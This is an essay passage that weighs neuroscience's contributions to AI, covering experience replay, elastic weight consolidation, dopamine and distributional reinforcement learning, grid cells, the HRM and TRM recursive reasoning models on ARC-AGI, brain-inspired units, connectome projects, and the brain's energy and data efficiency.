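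Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, conceded that many of the major developments in neural networks came from the mathematics of optimisation, such as better starting values for the weights. They thought engineers could still learn from the brain what to optimise. They hypothesised that the brain has many training objectives, which differ between regions and change as a child grows. For example, a baby's crude inborn rule, such as "two dots above a line", could pick out faces, and those examples could then train a much better face recogniser. Language models mostly learn from next-token prediction and then from rewards, so the proposal remains largely untested at their scale.

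Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, wanted AI to match animals' skills first. They proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial beaver would pass if its dam-building were indistinguishable from a real beaver's. They argued that abstract thought is a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement, so an AI with an animal's skills would be most of the way to human intelligence. Progress since then has gone in the opposite order. GPT-6 Astra improves results in number theory, and this did not require first building an AI with a mouse's skills. But the gap in physical skill they described remains. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a roadmap whose current draft dates from October, that no existing system can crack an egg, separate it and make an omelette in an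 unfamiliar kitchen.

### Experience replay and the hippocampus

DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned to play Atari games from screen pixels. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that trains on them in order keeps adjusting its weights for one situation and damages what it learned about others. DQN instead saved its last million frames and trained on small random samples of them, a technique called experience replay. In DeepMind's own comparison, published in *Nature* in 2015, the agent scored about 317 on Breakout with experience replay and about 10 without it.

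The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, does something similar. It can store an experience after a single exposure, and it replays the same patterns of activity during sleep and rest. The neocortex gradually learns from these replays. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that this division of labour protects the brain from catastrophic forgetting. Hassabis and colleagues say that such theories directly inspired DQN's memory, which they compare to "a very primitive hippocampus".

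Long-Ji Lin introduced experience replay to reinforcement learning in 1992, three years before McClelland's theory, because agents wasted experiences by using each one only once. McClelland's group, in turn, knew about catastrophic forgetting from artificial networks. Replay improved DQN a great deal, but at most part of the credit for the idea belongs to neuroscience.

### Elastic weight consolidation

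Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has a clearer biological origin. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons strengthen, and the tiny protrusions that carry them grow. Many of these protrusions stay enlarged for months while the animal learns other things. In one experiment, researchers used light to reverse the growth, and the mice lost the skill. The brain seems to protect important connections by making them harder to change.

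James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind built a counterpart in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). While the network learns a new task, B, training penalises changes to weights that matter for an old task, A. The loss, as *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives it but in simpler notation, is:

$$L = L_B + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - a_i)^2$$

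The first term is the ordinary error on task B. In the penalty, wᵢ is the current value of weight i and aᵢ is its value at the end of task A. Fᵢ measures how strongly the answers on task A depend on that weight, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Each weight behaves as if a spring tied it to its old value, with stiffness set by Fᵢ.

The two-weight network from the previous section multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. It has learned to output 1 for the inputs (1, 0), with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Because the second input was zero, w₂ had no effect on the output, so its spring has no stiffness. The network must now learn to output 3 for (1, 1). Ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 2 and 1, and the network then wrongly outputs 2 for (1, 0). With EWC, the spring holds w₁ at 1 and training raises w₂ to 2, so both outputs are correct.

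EWC does worse on that section's own example. The network starts with both weights at 1, so (1, 1) gives 2, and must then learn that (1, 0) gives 0. Both weights matter equally to the old fact, so EWC resists changing them equally. If the error is half the squared difference and λ is 1, the first weight stops at 0.5, the second stays at 1, and both answers are wrong by 0.5. Weights of 0 and 2 would get both right, but EWC doesn't reach them because it measures each weight's importance separately and has no term for one weight making up for a change in another. In a large network, many weights depend on each other in this way.

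EWC helps on small problems. In a 2025 replication, Loke, Quadri and colleagues trained networks on a sequence of tasks using scrambled or rotated images of handwritten digits. EWC reduced forgetting significantly but made the networks slightly worse at learning new tasks. Ferenc Huszár pointed out in 2018 that with three or more tasks, the original method's penalties give the earliest tasks too much weight. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that the penalty worked in practice.

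The goal of protecting important weights came from neuroscience, but the formula for importance, the Fisher information, came from statistics. Ten years later, labs still rely on retraining to update their large models.

### Finding AI's methods in the brain

The other benefit that Hassabis and colleagues expected was validation, and dopamine research provides a famous example. In the 1990s researchers found that dopamine neurons respond much like the error signal in temporal-difference learning, firing more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse.

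Distributional reinforcement learning extends the match between neuroscience and AI. If a slot machine pays either 10 coins or nothing, with equal probability, an ordinary agent learns the average, 5, which the machine never pays. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, for mathematical reasons, trained an agent to predict how likely each possible reward is. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 178 percent of a human player's, compared with 79 percent for DQN.

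Dabney and colleagues then looked for the same thing in the brain. Simple units can together learn a range of outcomes if some react more strongly to good surprises and others to bad ones. On the slot machine, a unit that gives good surprises three times the weight of bad ones settles on a prediction of 7.5, and a unit with the opposite weighting settles on 2.5. A payout of 5 is below the first unit's prediction and above the second's. In 2020 the team reported recordings of dopamine neurons in mice given rewards of unpredictable size. The same reward made some neurons fire more and others less, as the theory predicted.

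This was an impressive discovery about the brain, but it added little to the case for the AI method, which had already worked on Atari games. Evidence that the brain uses a method would be more useful if the method had so far failed. Doubt that the brain uses a method is also a poor reason to reject it. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain uses backpropagation, the procedure that traces a network's error back to each weight, yet nearly all of modern AI depends on it.

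Research on grid cells shows that a resemblance between an artificial network and the brain can mislead. Grid cells are neurons near the hippocampus that fire whenever an animal reaches any point of a regular triangular lattice across the floor. In 2018 a DeepMind team led by Andrea Banino trained a network to track its position from its own speed and turns, and some of its units developed grid-like patterns. An agent using this network took shortcuts and navigated virtual mazes better than comparison agents, and it got worse when the researchers switched off the most grid-like units. The result looked like evidence that grid cells are the natural solution to navigation.

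Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this idea in 2022 by training thousands of networks with different designs. Nearly all learned to track their position, but few developed grids. Grids appeared only under particular choices, especially in how the researchers encoded the position the network had to report. Banino's agent still navigated well, and its grid-like units helped it. But a network can evidently track position without such units, so the units are weak evidence that engineers should copy the brain's map.

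### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest controlled test of a brain-inspired design began in June 2025, when *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, a small network from the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. The paper cited three findings about the brain: higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, the levels work at different speeds, and feedback connections repeatedly refine the brain's representations.

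HRM has a slow module, H, for abstract planning and a fast module, L, for detailed computation. Each keeps a state, which is a list of numbers. The fast module updates its state several times, using the puzzle x and the slow module's state, and then the slow module updates once:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \quad \text{(repeated)}, \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L)$$

After a few of these cycles, the model reads its answer from the slow state. An outer loop then feeds both states back in and repeats the process up to 16 times. During training, the program adjusts the weights after every pass. Wang and colleagues traced errors back only through each module's last step, arguing that the brain probably doesn't store its whole history of activity. They compared the repeated weight adjustments to brain rhythms that control when learning happens.

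HRM had 27 million weights and no pretraining. Trained on about 1,000 examples, it scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 34.5 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini and 21.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Social media posts about it drew more than four million views.

In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on hidden puzzles. HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1, which the team considered impressive for a model of its size, and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The team then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training pipeline. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more compute, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

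Most of the gain came from the outer loop, which got less attention in the original paper. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The loop mattered most during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass at test time.

The team also trained HRM on only the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the evaluation set. Its score fell just from 41 to 31 percent, so HRM was mostly fitting the puzzles it would be tested on. As input, it received an identifier for each puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it couldn't attempt a puzzle whose identifier was missing from its training.

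The advertised 27 million weights also leave out the table that stores those identifiers. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted about 449 million learned numbers in that table, so the advertised weights are about 6 percent of the total.

#### A smaller model without the biology

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, October 2025) dropped the biological argument. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one two-layer network instead of HRM's two larger ones, and treats the slow state as the current draft of the answer and the fast state as rough working. With about a quarter of HRM's advertised weights, plus a similar table of identifiers, TRM beat HRM on ARC-AGI-1, where it scored 45 percent, and on ARC-AGI-2. The accompanying table compares HRM's choices with simpler ones. Its ARC-AGI-1 figures are ARC Prize's results as Jolicoeur-Martineau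 reports them, and its Sudoku figures come from her own experiments on very hard puzzles.

| Brain-inspired choice | Simpler choice | Test | Brain-inspired | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and slow modules | ordinary network, one forward pass | ARC-AGI-1 | 39.0% | 35.7% |
| Trace errors through the last step only | trace them through the whole last cycle | Sudoku | 56.5% | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for fast and slow work | one shared network | Sudoku | 82.4% | 87.4% |
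| Separate fast and slow states | a single state | Sudoku | 87.4% | 71.9% |

The shortcut that Wang and colleagues had defended as biologically plausible did by far the most harm. Only the separate states were clearly worth keeping, and Jolicoeur-Martineau explains their advantage without reference to the brain, arguing that a model that has to store its draft answer and its intermediate reasoning in the same place loses one or the other.

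Later work provides more evidence for the idea of different speeds. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) went back to a single state but let some parts of it change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow parts. Their model beat TRM by 3.8 points on the Sudoku test and TRM's published ARC-AGI-1 score by 5.4 points. They think the slow parts keep the network from memorising its training puzzles.

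Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, retrained HRM, TRM and a third design on the same data. They then compared using separate fast and slow networks with using one shared network of equal size, and neither was better across all tasks. Looping helped a lot on some tasks. An ordinary network without loops solved 18 percent of the Sudokus and 8 percent of the mazes, while HRM solved 50 and 71 percent. On ARC-AGI-1 the difference was small, with 33.5 percent for the ordinary network and 40.3 percent for HRM. Neri and colleagues added a third, intermediate speed to such models and found no consistent benefit, but on their small budget every version solved almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence either way.

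Repeated feedback was one of the three brain findings that Wang and colleagues started from in designing HRM, and repetition does help. But engineers already had this idea. As ARC Prize notes, the earlier Universal Transformer also had a refinement loop and a learned signal for when to stop. The more specific ideas from the brain, a two-level hierarchy and local error signals, added little or had to be removed.

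Sapient has since applied its design to language with HRM-Text, a model with one billion weights. Sapient Intelligence (2026) announced the model in May 2026 and said it needed up to 1,000 times fewer training tokens than leading models. The technical paper, *HRM-Text* (2026), calls the model an existence proof that highly efficient pretraining is possible. The model combines the two-speed architecture with a different training objective, aimed at completing tasks, so the efficiency could come from either. Only a comparison with an ordinary transformer trained on the same text with the same objective can show how much the hierarchy contributes, and the first HRM is a good reason to ask for one.

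### New units, wiring diagrams and Astera

Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues at the Simons Foundation's Flatiron Institute want to replace the ReLU, the standard unit of neural networks. A ReLU adds up its current inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. It has no memory, and it is based on a simple model of a neuron from 1943. The Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks* describes their alternative, the rectified spectral unit (ReSU), which picks out whatever in its recent input best predicts the near future. It learns to do this from its own input, without backpropagation.

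The team, which presented the work in January 2026, trained a network of ReSUs on videos of photographs drifting across the view. The network developed filters that respond to what happened a moment earlier, and units that respond only to movement in one direction. Both resemble parts of the fruit fly's visual system. This is a proof of principle, and the next step is to test whether ReSUs do a useful task better than ReLUs. Given Schaeffer's work on grid cells, a resemblance to biology is weak evidence that they will.

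Other groups are trying to learn from the brain's wiring. MICrONS, the largest map of the connections in a piece of mammalian brain, contains two types of excitatory connection. Denis Turcu and colleagues at the Allen Institute suspect that each type corresponds to a different way of learning. Their model can switch between backpropagation and Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active together. In May 2026 Turcu said they were close to releasing their findings.

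Earlier work on fly wiring had the same problem as HRM. *Using Connectome Features to Constrain Echo State Networks* (2022) reports that networks with wiring taken from a fruit fly's brain predicted better and more consistently. But the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the whole wiring pattern or just some feature of it that an engineer could build in much more simply.

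In The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, a former manager of the MICrONS programme is more optimistic and proposes a private institute with at least $1 billion. The manager predicts that it could map the circuits for decision-making in several species within five years, then use what it learned to build language models that reason better. Nothing so far suggests that going from a map to a better model would be quick. About half a century passed between Hubel and Wiesel's recordings and the success of convolutional networks in 2012.

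Astera has announced plans but no results yet. To justify choosing Dileep George, McCaleb cites his earlier work, including a program at Vicarious that broke text-based CAPTCHAs (the distorted letters websites use to keep bots out) with human-like data efficiency. That is evidence that brain-inspired methods can learn a narrow task from few examples. Astera says it will share its neuroscience only outside traditional journals, hoping to publish faster and show more of the process. That might include failed experiments, which would help outsiders judge the programme.

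### How much transformers owe to the brain

The transformer is the hardest advance to reconcile with the view that neuroscience drives AI. In Gundlach's experiments, it accounted for 72 percent of the efficiency gained since 2012, and it replaced the LSTM, which had closer ties to brain research. Hassabis and colleagues saw close parallels between the LSTM and earlier recurrent networks, which neuroscience had directly inspired.

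Proponents reply that the idea for attention, the transformer's main operation, came from the brain. In a language model, attention compares each token with every earlier one, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average the information those tokens carry. In 2022 Zador and colleagues wrote that the brain had "loosely inspired" attention-based networks. In their 2026 roadmap, Zador and colleagues went further and wrote that the major leaps in AI share a common origin in neuroscience.

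The weaker wording fits the history better. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues brought attention to machine translation in 2014 to solve an engineering problem. A translation network had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences, and attention gave it access to the original words. The operation also differs from attention in the brain. A person in a crowded room attends to one region after another because the visual system can't process everything at once, while a transformer keeps an exact record of its entire input and compares all of it in parallel.

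Transformers draw little on neuroscience, but their success doesn't show that engineers can also find continual learning without its help. A transformer's fixed weights are one of its biggest differences from a brain. Still, the next important architecture might draw nothing from neuroscience.

### Twenty watts and a small amount of data

The strongest reply to sceptics is that brains still do far more with less energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years, while training GPT-3 took more than 1,000, according to Zador and colleagues' 2022 paper. GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 100,000 graphics processors. If each one drew a kilowatt, a month of training would have used 72,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run 20,000 brains for twenty years.

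This comparison exaggerates the brain's advantage in one way, because a company can copy a trained model, while every brain has to learn from the beginning. If a million people use a model that took 1,000 megawatt-hours to train, each person's share is one kilowatt-hour, about what a brain uses in two days.

The energy gap may also have more to do with the hardware than with the brain's algorithms. Neurons communicate in brief pulses, and a typical neuron in the cortex may send fewer than one a second, so most of the brain is quiet most of the time. A graphics processor runs nearly all its circuits at full speed. Even engineers who fully understood the brain's algorithm might need a different kind of chip to run it on 20 watts. A system that uses less energy also isn't necessarily more intelligent.

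The data gap is more directly relevant to intelligence. The 150 million or so words a person encounters by the age of twenty are a tiny fraction of what a leading model trains on. Sight and touch supply more data, but a child blind from birth still learns to speak from very little language.

One objection is that evolution already pretrained the brain. Animals are born with many of the skills they need, as Anthony Zador and colleagues themselves stress, so a lifetime's experience is only the last stage of training. Zador answered part of this objection in 2019 by arguing that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections one by one. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 450 times as much.

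So evolution must have passed on compact instructions for growing a brain that learns quickly, rather than anything like a library of facts. This means a short recipe for efficient learning exists. The genome doesn't show how hard that recipe is to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. Tsao's experiments at Astera might uncover some of it. Jolicoeur-Martineau's small network, which learned hard Sudokus from 1,000 puzzles after she removed the biology, suggests that engineers can find other parts on their own.
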